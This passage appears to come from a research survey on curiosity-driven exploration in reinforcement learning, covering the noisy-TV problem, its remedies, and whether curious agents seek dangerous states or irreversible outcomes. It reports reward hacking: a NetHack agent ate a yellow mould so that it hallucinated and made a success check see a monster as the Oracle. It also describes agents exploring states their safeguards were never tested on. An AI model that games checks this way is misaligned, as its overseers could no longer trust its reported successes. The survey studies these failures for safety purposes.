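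The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. To turn screens into features, they compared the curiosity module's encoder, which keeps what helps identify the agent's last action, with a fixed random network.

The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. In long enough runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the trap was not always permanent, at least when the maze also offered a task reward.

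The curiosity module should in principle ignore a television that the agent cannot affect. This filtering fails when the agent has a remote control, because a change of channel is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button. The encoder is therefore likely to keep the picture among its features, but the forward model still cannot predict which picture will come next.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves one maze and enters another, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with the curiosity module and no task reward repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Someone looking only at the score would have thought the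 agent was exploring well, but it was covering less and less of the maze.

### Flowers and waves in *Pokémon Red*

Agents can get stuck on noise even when their bonus doesn't depend on prediction. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems. One is from the programmer Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. The game involves long journeys between towns, and tens of thousands of actions can pass before a significant reward.

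Whidden's program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step, it looked for the stored screens most similar to the current one. If none was within a set distance, called the novelty threshold, the agent received a reward and the program added the new screen to the store.

The bonus worked at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. These movements kept producing screens that differed from every stored one by more than the threshold, so the agent could earn reward more easily by watching them than by walking to the next town. A few moving parts are enough to cause this. If ten characters could each stand in any of four places, they would make 4¹⁰ arrangements, or about a million.

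Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This is one developer's account rather than a controlled comparison, but it shows the cause clearly, because changing one setting was enough to get the agent exploring. However, a higher threshold also hides small differences that matter, such as a door that has opened. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent which receives descriptions ("there are flowers here") instead of pixels would escape this trap, but might find endless novelty in the descriptions instead.

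### Predicting a fixed target

In random network distillation, the predictor is trained to match the output of a fixed target network, so the thing it predicts isn't random. A coin flip can produce only two images, so the predictor soon learns the target's output for both and the bonus fades. OpenAI called the method "immune" to the noisy-TV problem.

That claim was too strong. Distillation protects against randomness among a few familiar outcomes but not against a source with a very large supply of different ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an extra action that replaced the next frame with images drawn at random from a large collection. The agents trained only on their bonuses, and both the distillation agent and one with the curiosity module got stuck. The target network still gave a fixed output for every image, but new images kept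 arriving that were unlike those the predictor had trained on.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed another remedy in 2019. The agent trains several forward models on its experience, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions. In a new room, the models have little data, so their predictions differ. Two models that estimate the lamp's chance of changing at 0.2 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09. After many coin flips, both models put the chance of heads near one half. If they give 0.49 and 0.51, the variance is 0.0001. The models still can't predict individual flips, but their estimates nearly match, so the bonus almost disappears.

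Mavor-Parker and colleagues simulated a corridor in which one zone followed a smooth curve and the other returned random numbers. Disagreement among their models fell over time in both zones, as the theory predicts.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reports a harder test in *MountainCar*, a simulation in which a car moves in a valley. The experimenters divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, and agents that explored with ensemble disagreement visited 91 per cent of them. When the experimenters added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, coverage fell to 61 per cent. Disagreement takes time to fade even at a random source, and the agent can waste many steps there before it does. Training several models also takes more computation, and models that all make the same mistake agree with one another, so the agent gets no bonus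 for finding out that they are wrong.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train one network with two outputs. One is a prediction of the next state, and the other is an estimate of how far off that prediction will be because of chance. The bonus is

squared error − η × estimated noise variance

where η (eta) sets how much of the estimate to subtract. The network learns the variance v by minimising a loss that, for an average squared error e, has the form e/(2v) + (λ/2) ln v. A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second, and the minimum is at v = e/λ. With λ (lambda) at 1, the estimate for the coin settles at 0.25. Subtracting it from the error of 0.25 leaves an average bonus of zero.

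The first test of this method used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, but with the noise subtracted, the bonus eventually became the same for both kinds. In grid mazes with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. This greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but had almost no effect on the agent that subtracted the noise. That agent also did much better than the others in the two video games with random images.

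In those games the researchers set λ to 1 and η to 2. With these values, the formula gives a negative average bonus to a source of noise that the network has fully learned, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. Without the added noise of the television, however, random network distillation and the curiosity module both did better than the new agent, which worked from raw pixels.

The most important weakness is that the network learns its noise estimates from the agent's past experience. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may become less reliable the further the agent goes into new territory. If the network treats unfamiliarity as noise, it cancels the bonus in a place the agent could have learned about, while underestimating the noise lets the agent get stuck on it again.

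### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's second agent of 1991 earned its reward for improvements in prediction. Watching a coin brings no lasting improvement, so it earns nothing. Hou and colleagues adapted this idea to large neural networks. Their bonus is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

A second network predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before the latest update. In the lamp example, going from one earlier observation to two reduces the error from 1/9 to 1/16, for a bonus of ln(16/9), or about 0.58. Going from 100 to 101 gives a bonus of about 0.02. At the coin, the old and new errors are almost equal, so the average bonus is close to zero from early on.

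The second network smooths out the effect of chance on the bonus. If the agent compared two saved models on one observation, the difference could be negative even when the agent had learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the smoothed bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from step to step, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say what happens otherwise.

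On the digit pairs, the learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both fixed and random pairs after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtraction bonus took about 400 steps and was temporarily higher for one kind of pair than the other. In a three-room maze with 2,176 states, the learning-progress agent visited the most states in both noisy conditions, averaging 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing still triggered a random image. Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance from earlier states in the same episode visited the most, with 1,276.

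The *MountainCar* experiment compared learning progress with the other remedies:

| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Curiosity module | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

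Learning progress lost the least to noise, but its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain because each method had only five runs, and the reported spread was about 15 percentage points for learning progress and 5 for the ensemble. Without noise, four other methods covered more cells than learning progress. The noise-subtracting agent did much worse here than in its designers' own experiments, which is a reason for caution about methods tested only by their inventors, including learning progress.

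A learning-progress bonus can also fail to keep an agent exploring something that is learnable but difficult. If the forward model needs a thousand visits before its predictions start to improve, the agent gets almost no bonus for the first 999 and may leave too early.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a theoretical agent that is not attracted to noise. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world, each with a probability, and chooses its actions to gain as much information as possible about which one is true. In the most general version, the list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and the agent gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

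Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show how this separates ignorance from chance. The agent's probability for an observation e is

ξ(e) = Σ w × ν(e)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, w is the agent's confidence in a hypothesis, and ν(e) is the probability that this hypothesis gives to the observation. The weights w express the agent's uncertainty, and the probabilities ν(e) express the noise. The knowledge-seeking agent's reward is its information gain, which depends on changes in the weights.

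An earlier design, the entropy-seeking agent, earns a reward of −ln ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability it assigned to observation e. It therefore prefers improbable observations, whatever the cause. It receives about 0.69 for each flip of a coin it knows to be fair, while the knowledge-seeking agent receives nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both designs eventually behave optimally in all deterministic computable environments. In a random environment, however, the entropy-seeking agent watches the noise instead of finding out which environment it is in, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

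Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. However, its only goal is information, so it has no reason to avoid damage that leaves it free to keep learning.

The researchers tested the agent in a variety of toy experiments. No practical system can maintain a list of all computable environments, and Aslanides and colleagues stress that such algorithms are models of rational behaviour, not efficient learning methods. The proofs show that an agent can in principle be curious without being attracted to noise, but the practical remedies only approximate this.

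### Where an agent goes when noise no longer holds it

An agent that no longer gets stuck on noise should be drawn more precisely to states where its knowledge is incomplete, and these may often be untested states. This is an inference from how the bonuses work, since none of these experiments included a safeguard.

The cost predictor in the maze example was trained on recordings from the first ten junctions. If there is a television at the third junction, an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus may stay there, where the cost predictor has plenty of data. If its designers switch to a learning-progress bonus, the agent soon gets no bonus for watching the television. It still gets a bonus in the other rooms near the entrance until it has learned them, and after that only in the rooms further on. The better bonus therefore removes an obstacle that had accidentally kept the agent in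 tested territory.

The match would be closest if the agent's forward model and the cost predictor had been trained on the same recordings. Both would then lack data about the same rooms, so a bonus for epistemic uncertainty would be highest roughly where the safeguard had the least training data. The safeguard would not necessarily fail in those rooms.

In other cases, the agent may predict well where the safeguard does not, because it has explored rooms that the recordings never covered. The agent's model also predicts what will happen, while the safeguard predicts how much harm it will do. The agent may be able to predict exactly how a glass vase will fall and break, and so get no bonus for knocking it over, even though the safeguard was never trained on broken glass. Researchers could test how often this happens by measuring the agent's bonus and the safeguard's error in each state and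 checking whether they rise together.

Flaws in the remedies further weaken the inference that agents rewarded for novelty seek out untested states. Overestimating the noise in unfamiliar territory would keep the agent from exploring beyond what it knows. A learning-progress bonus may favour moderately unfamiliar states over the strangest ones, because the agent's model improves faster in the former.

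## Do curious agents seek out dangerous or unintended states?

The agents that got stuck on televisions and animated flowers came to no harm. Other agents rewarded for novelty have been able to reach hazards and loopholes, and their behaviour has three possible explanations. The agent may be attracted to danger itself. If so, it should keep returning to a hazard after the hazard has become familiar. Or it may be attracted to rarity, and hazards may just be among the rarest things it encounters. If so, a harmless place that is equally rare should attract it just as much. Or it may be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way its designers did not intend. If so, closing the loophole should end the behaviour.

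These explanations call for different precautions. If agents are drawn to danger, designers could deal with this by penalising the dangers they know about. An attraction to rarity is harder to guard against, because it also draws agents to states that nobody has thought to penalise.

### Playing near skulls and laser gates

Burda and colleagues noticed that their random-network-distillation agent often settled into repeatedly interacting with the many deadly hazards in *Montezuma's Revenge* once it had collected all the task rewards it could get reliably. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that periodically vanish. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*.

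Their tentative explanation was that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. A count-based bonus shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose the agent has spent 10,000 frames on the floor of a room and 100 in the air above a skull. With a bonus of κ/√N, another frame on the floor earns κ/100 and another above the skull earns κ/10, ten times as much. The distillation bonus follows this formula only loosely.

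With enough jumps, the skull should become as familiar to the agent as the floor. The danger slows this down, because an agent that fails a jump loses a life and has to cross safe ground to get back. If the agent spends 100 frames on safe ground for every frame above the skull, the bonus above the skull stays ten times higher than on safe ground throughout training, although both shrink. A safe ledge that took as long to reach would have the same advantage, so on this account the agent is attracted to rarely visited states, whether or not they are dangerous.

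A chart of the bonus over a single episode fits this account. Of the spikes that Burda and colleagues labelled, eight marked narrow escapes from an enemy, four marked lost lives and three marked difficult obstacles. They attributed the largest spike to the agent's first contact with a torch, a collectible object rather than a hazard. But the agent also lost a life at about that moment, so the chart doesn't cleanly separate novelty from danger.

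Movement may also explain part of the behaviour. Skulls, gates and bridges all change on their own, and combined with the agent's position they produce many slightly different screens, much as the walking characters did in *Pokémon Red*. An experimenter could test this by replacing the skull with a harmless object that moves in the same way. Burda and colleagues' short description of what they saw can't settle the question.

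The training setup also gave the agent less reason to avoid risk, because the novelty bonus continued after "game over". The agent turned to the hazards only when it had little more to gain from the task. If more points had been within reach, or the penalty for dying had been larger, the same bonus might not have kept it near the hazards.

### Staying alive because the start is dull

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents only on a bonus for prediction error, with no task reward. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated-robot tasks, two mazes, and a version of *Pong* with a learning agent on both sides. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can learn to get a high score from a reward of one point for every step it stays alive.

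Without that signal, death was "just another transition", and the agents had a reason to avoid it only if it was boring. It usually was, because dying sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. The agents therefore learned to stay alive. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The more bricks the ball hits in a row, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. When the player runs out of lives, the wall returns to its uniform starting pattern, which earns little bonus. So the agent kept the ball in play, and its score rose as a side effect.

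Agents that used the curiosity module's encoder scored more than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents that used a fixed random network did so in 70 per cent. (The caption to the chart of all 48 games gives about 71 and 67 per cent for most of training.) In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in such games has little to do with exploration, or that the agent explored inefficiently. They credit the good results partly to game designers, who lay out their games so that players who look for new things also make progress.

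The reward gave no value to staying alive. The agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start, where familiar rooms earned little bonus. Suppose an agent is late in the twenty-junction maze. New rooms earn 0.1 per step, while the familiar opening earns 0.001 per step and takes 14 steps to replay. By dying, the agent loses 14 × 0.099, or about 1.4, in bonuses. A new way of dying that earned a bonus of 2 would outweigh that loss. If the designers redrew the maze after every death, the opening would be as new as the later rooms, and the agent would lose nothing by dying. An agent that had already exhausted the later rooms would even gain by it. Outside a simulation there may be no restart, and proofs about irreversible events address that case.

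Curiosity can take an agent into an unintended state that it was not looking for, as happened in *Pong*. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies grew longer until the emulator, the program that runs the game, reached a limit. It began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. The long rallies had been earning bonuses well before that, so the fault itself need not have attracted the agents. Their curiosity kept the game running far longer than usual, and the software failed under conditions in which it had probably never been run.

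### A humanoid that slides on its hips

Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which Batra and colleagues deliberately let a simulated humanoid robot enter unintended states by removing the height limit from its walking simulation. Such simulations usually end the trial and return the robot to the start if its torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and stops the robot's thrashing on the ground from counting against the good steps it took before it fell.

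Batra and colleagues used the algorithm from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds an archive of different gaits. It draws on novelty search but also looks for gaits that perform well. The archive sorted gaits by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that values near zero were impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. Without the limit, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, so both feet scored close to zero.

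Falling would damage a real robot, but it carried no penalty in the simulation, so this case doesn't show that the algorithm was attracted to danger. The rarity of the behaviour explains the result better. The algorithm was designed to find gaits for every level of foot contact, and its archive had an empty place for gaits with almost none. The result also resembles reward hacking, because the designers meant foot contact to distinguish between ways of walking, and the hip slide gets an extreme value without being a walk. These two explanations are hard to separate when novelty is part of what the algorithm optimises. Dharna and colleagues point to an earlier case in which a search for diverse behaviours turned a six-legged robot upside down so that it could move without its feet touching the ground.

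The height limit was a hand-written rule, and the agent did not find a way around it. But the limit ended every trial as soon as the torso dropped below it, so nobody had seen what a robot could learn to do there. When the researchers removed the limit, the algorithm found a use for those lower positions.

### A hallucinated Oracle

In *NetHack*, an agent got past a check that was still in force. *NetHack* is a 1987 dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster. In one standard research task, the agent earns a reward only for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents on this task with an extra reward derived from a language model. They gave the model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and had it choose the better message in each pair. They then trained a reward model on these choices. An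 agent earned a reward for each message that the reward model rated highly enough, and less each time the same message reappeared in an episode. The intrinsic reward therefore combined a count-based bonus with a language model's assessment of what counts as progress.

With this reward added to the task reward, the agents succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts (Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent). No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. Yet the agents almost never went beyond the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. They then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle. The program that checks for success uses the appearance of a nearby character,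 so it recorded a success.

The agents risked standing next to a monster without fighting back for the sake of the task reward. The intrinsic reward alone seems to have made agents more careful. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments, agents trained only on the game score rushed down into levels they were too weak for, while agents trained only on the intrinsic reward stayed alive longer and killed more monsters.

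According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the model-derived reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game, which would explain why earlier algorithms had missed the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which gives a bonus for novelty, but the agent learned nothing useful on this task. Its success rate was also zero on easier tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. An agent has to be good at surviving before it can find and eat a yellow mould, and this one may not have had the skill.

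Reward hacking is the best explanation, because the hallucinations earned the agent task reward. The agent trained on the task reward alone never learned to hallucinate, and an agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone would have earned nothing for a false Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce unacceptable behaviour when added together. Exploration bonuses are normally added to a task reward in the same way.

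Small changes also affected the outcome. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model while keeping nearly the same meaning, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. In a modified task that counted a success only if the player was not hallucinating, the agents still did well, though they succeeded less often than before.

The success check was ordinary code, not a learned safeguard, but it failed in an untested state. Its flaw had no effect until an agent could survive long enough to hallucinate beside a monster. The agent that explored most effectively was the first to do this.

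### Counting accidents with and without a bonus

Of these cases, only the *NetHack* experiments include a direct comparison with a similar agent that had no novelty drive. The obvious test is to train the same agent on a safety benchmark with and without an exploration bonus, and count how often each version breaks the safety limits. No preprint from 2024 to 2026 seems to report such a count, so the size of any effect is unknown.

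*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Its agents explored a grid that contained lava, which killed them, and ice, on which they slid unpredictably. Instead of a task reward, each agent received one intrinsic reward. Some were rewarded for visiting rarely seen states, some for information gain, and others for empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. The researchers ran each kind of agent for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds and recorded how many new states it discovered and how often it died.

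The agents rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but they often risked death because they kept going back to the ice to learn exactly how it behaved, and slid from there into the lava. The agents rewarded for empowerment never died, because they stayed where they started. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agents explored most of the grid, avoided areas they could not control once they recognised them, and discovered more states per death. Agents that learned from images over a million steps showed a similar but weaker benefit from the combination.

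The curious agents went to the ice because its effects took many visits to learn, and the lava itself does not seem to have attracted them. Suppose an agent needs 30 slides to learn the odds on one icy tile, and one slide in ten ends in the lava. The agent will die three times on average while learning about that tile. A solid tile beside the lava behaves the same way every time, so the agent can learn it in one or two visits and leave. This supports the view that curious agents run into danger where it coincides with something they have yet to learn. But every agent in the main comparison had some kind of intrinsic reward, so the experiment can't show how many deaths curiosity adds.

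Agents that explore more widely can also make fewer mistakes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same language-model agent with and without an intrinsic penalty that led it to explore more broadly. The agent used commands such as "go to", "open" and "examine", and the researchers counted how often it tried an action that the environment did not allow at that moment. With the penalty, the number of these violations after the first in each episode fell from 9.87 to 4.65 on one set of tasks and from 10.12 to 5.09 on another. The violations were not dangerous, so the result may not carry over to safety limits.

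A direct test of exploration bonuses would need to count violations throughout training, since that is when the bonus is active. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far an agent's cost exceeds its budget, averaged over all of training. A value of 0.5 means the average overshoot was half the budget. On one humanoid task, all but one method exceeded the budget during training, although all were within it by the end, so final results alone would not have shown the violations.

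How the unsafe steps are spread out also matters. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that total cost treats a few severe episodes the same as many mild ones. They propose measuring the expected longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. Ten unsafe steps in a row give a longest run of 10, while ten isolated unsafe steps give a longest run of 1, although both have a total cost of 10. This measure could distinguish an agent that passes briefly through dangerous states on its way to something new from one that stays in them.

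### Novel situations and system failures

Software testing provides some evidence that unfamiliar situations and failures tend to coincide. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes CureFuzz, a program that looks for situations in which another system fails, such as when a self-driving car crashes in a simulator. CureFuzz uses a novelty measure to decide where to search next, and it was less effective at finding crashes when the researchers removed this measure.

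CureFuzz suggests that situations unfamiliar to the searcher were often ones that the tested system handled badly. If the same holds for an agent's own safeguards, an agent that seeks only rare states could end up in states where those safeguards fail, even if it doesn't seek danger. Because CureFuzz was designed to find failures, it can't show that curious agents prefer dangerous states.

Designers can also use a measure of novelty to make a system more cautious. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent calculates its prediction error much as a curious agent would, but earns no reward for it. Instead, a larger error lowers the level of estimated danger at which a safety mechanism intervenes. For example, if the threshold were 0.8 in familiar traffic and 0.2 where the agent's predictions are worst, an estimated danger of 0.5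 would trigger an intervention only in the second case.

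## Must a thorough explorer eventually do something irreversible?

In most of the experiments so far, a curious agent that died started again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that get no restart. It proves that any agent thorough enough to meet a certain standard of eventual optimality will, with probability 1, end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated". How much this matters for real systems depends on how strict the standard is and how long "eventually" takes.

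### Environments where every mistake can be undone

An environment is ergodic if an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. The version of the maze in which each wrong door sends the agent back one junction is ergodic, provided the agent can also walk back from the goal. If one door opens onto a pit with no way out, the maze is no longer ergodic, however harmless the other doors are. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that in an ergodic environment, a policy that gives every action some chance will visit every state in the end. (The word also has a statistical sense. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to rewards whose average over one long run matches the average over many runs.)

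In an ergodic environment, a mistake only delays the agent. This makes proofs about exploration much easier, because the agent can try everything and make up the loss later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes agents can recover from any error. Some proofs assume that the agent is reset at regular intervals, and others that it can reach every state from every other. A third group compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as perfect if nothing it could do there would help.

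Exploration bonuses often rely on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that this assumption lets an algorithm explore by simply favouring rarely visited states. They add that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much.

### Asymptotic optimality

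Cohen and colleagues define an agent's value as its expected future reward, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Under weak asymptotic optimality, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.

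Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that pays a point with probability 2/3 and one that pays a point with probability 1/3. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, its probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1. If it is only weakly asymptotically optimal, it may keep pulling the worse lever with probability 1 on some steps, as long as the share of such steps approaches zero.

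The standard ignores past mistakes, because the best achievable value is the best from the agent's current position. Exploration theorists more often ask for sublinear regret, a stronger standard under which the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best it could have done from the beginning, goes to zero. Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps wherever traps exist. Cohen and colleagues show that meeting even the weaker standard dooms an agent.

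Their theorem also assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. This assumption is called No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, an environment that gives the maximum reward on nine of every ten steps and zero on the tenth satisfies the assumption, because with a discount γ of 0.99 the value stays near 0.9.

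Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible only as long as the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, such as 1 per cent.

The event could be the agent painting a wall blue. The paper's title comes from choosing the agent's own destruction as the event. If its destruction becomes inaccessible instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even pens give people the capacity to destroy themselves, so removing every means of self-destruction also removes many ordinary abilities. They concede that the label does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. The label also misleads when an agent's surroundings grow steadily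 safer. Because the definition requires a fixed minimum probability, such an agent can count as incapacitated without losing any useful ability.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take any plan that a program could carry out and any recognisable situation that recurs for ever. Suppose the agent completes the plan in that situation five times and then never again.
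2. Imagine a second world, identical to the real one until the agent completes the plan a sixth time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward for ever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. The agent never completes the plan a sixth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, an agent one step away from completing the plan could have a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, this agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap keeps reappearing, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.
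5. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues prove this "Try Everything" lemma for plans of one step and then extend it one step at a time.
6. If destruction stays accessible, some plan has at least a fixed chance of causing it on each attempt. With a chance of 1 per cent, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004. Over infinitely many attempts, the probability is zero.

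The agent only has to be unable to rule out that jumping off a cliff leads to paradise, however unlikely it thinks this is. One failed jump does not rule it out, because the next might lead there. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about opportunities that recur on a positive share of steps. They also report that the same happens to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even if the true environment contains a heaven. Two of these agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts by maximising expected information gain, as the knowledge-seeking agent does. They lack its protection against traps, perhaps because each burst has a limited length and information lost after the burst ends does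 not count.

### How long "eventually" can take

The theorem gives no date. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and 1 per cent of its exploratory actions are irreversible. Its chance of avoiding all of them for T steps is

(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/T)

which is close to e^(−0.01 × (ln T + 0.58)). The result depends heavily on how fast exploration fades:

| Steps | Explores on 1% of steps | Explores at rate 1/t | Explores at rate 1/t² |
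|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 million | e^−100, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 1 billion | e^−100,000 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

At a constant rate of 1 per cent, the agent's chance of having avoided disaster falls to one half after about 7,000 steps. At a rate of 1/t, this takes about 7 × 10²⁹ steps, which is more than a million times the age of the universe for an agent taking a million steps per second. Disaster is certain in the limit at either rate, but it is a practical problem only at the constant rate.

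The risk depends on how many exploratory actions the agent takes, not on how much time passes. In a million steps, the agent with the constant rate explores about 10,000 times and the agent with the 1/t rate only about 14 times. An exploration bonus leads an agent to try many new actions in a short time. If each of the maze's 80 doors carried a 1 per cent risk of permanent ruin, an agent that tried every door once would have only about a 45 per cent chance of surviving.

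An agent that explores at a rate of 1/t² will probably never make an irreversible mistake, but it explores fewer than two times on average. It will leave most options untried, so it cannot be asymptotically optimal. Even a rate of 1/t can be too low for asymptotic optimality, because random exploration at that rate may miss features of the world that appear at ever longer intervals.

The table assumes that the risk of each exploratory action stays at 1 per cent. An ordinary agent might learn to recognise cliffs, and if its risk fell fast enough, it could explore forever with a good chance of survival. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot protect itself this way, because it must keep trying even plans it has good reason to think are fatal.

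### Does the theorem apply to practical agents?

Practical agents are not designed to be optimal in every computable environment. An agent trained on Atari games isn't guaranteed to be, and designers can build in the knowledge that cliffs do not lead to paradise. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world could not confine itself to a few simple environments. But they also show that a rational agent may choose not to meet this standard, using a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments.

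In the example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will give 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent then stops exploring, although the second button may still give 1 at every step from some later point on.

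The theorem does not apply to this agent because it accepts that it may never find the best option. The choice between risking ruin and leaving options untested also arises in much smaller environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent with no further information cannot guarantee a good result. Dropping the requirement to be certain of finding the best option therefore removes the certainty of ruin, but the agent must then leave some options untried, gamble or get information from elsewhere.

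A second objection is that the result is only asymptotic, and the table shows how much that can matter. However, a related result covers agents that act for a set number of steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score an agent by multiplying its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps.

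Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. Stopping after a finite number of steps therefore doesn't reliably protect against catastrophe. This worst case assumes that the mentor's behaviour may be too complex to learn. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can ask less and less often, and its total chance of catastrophe still approaches the mentor's.

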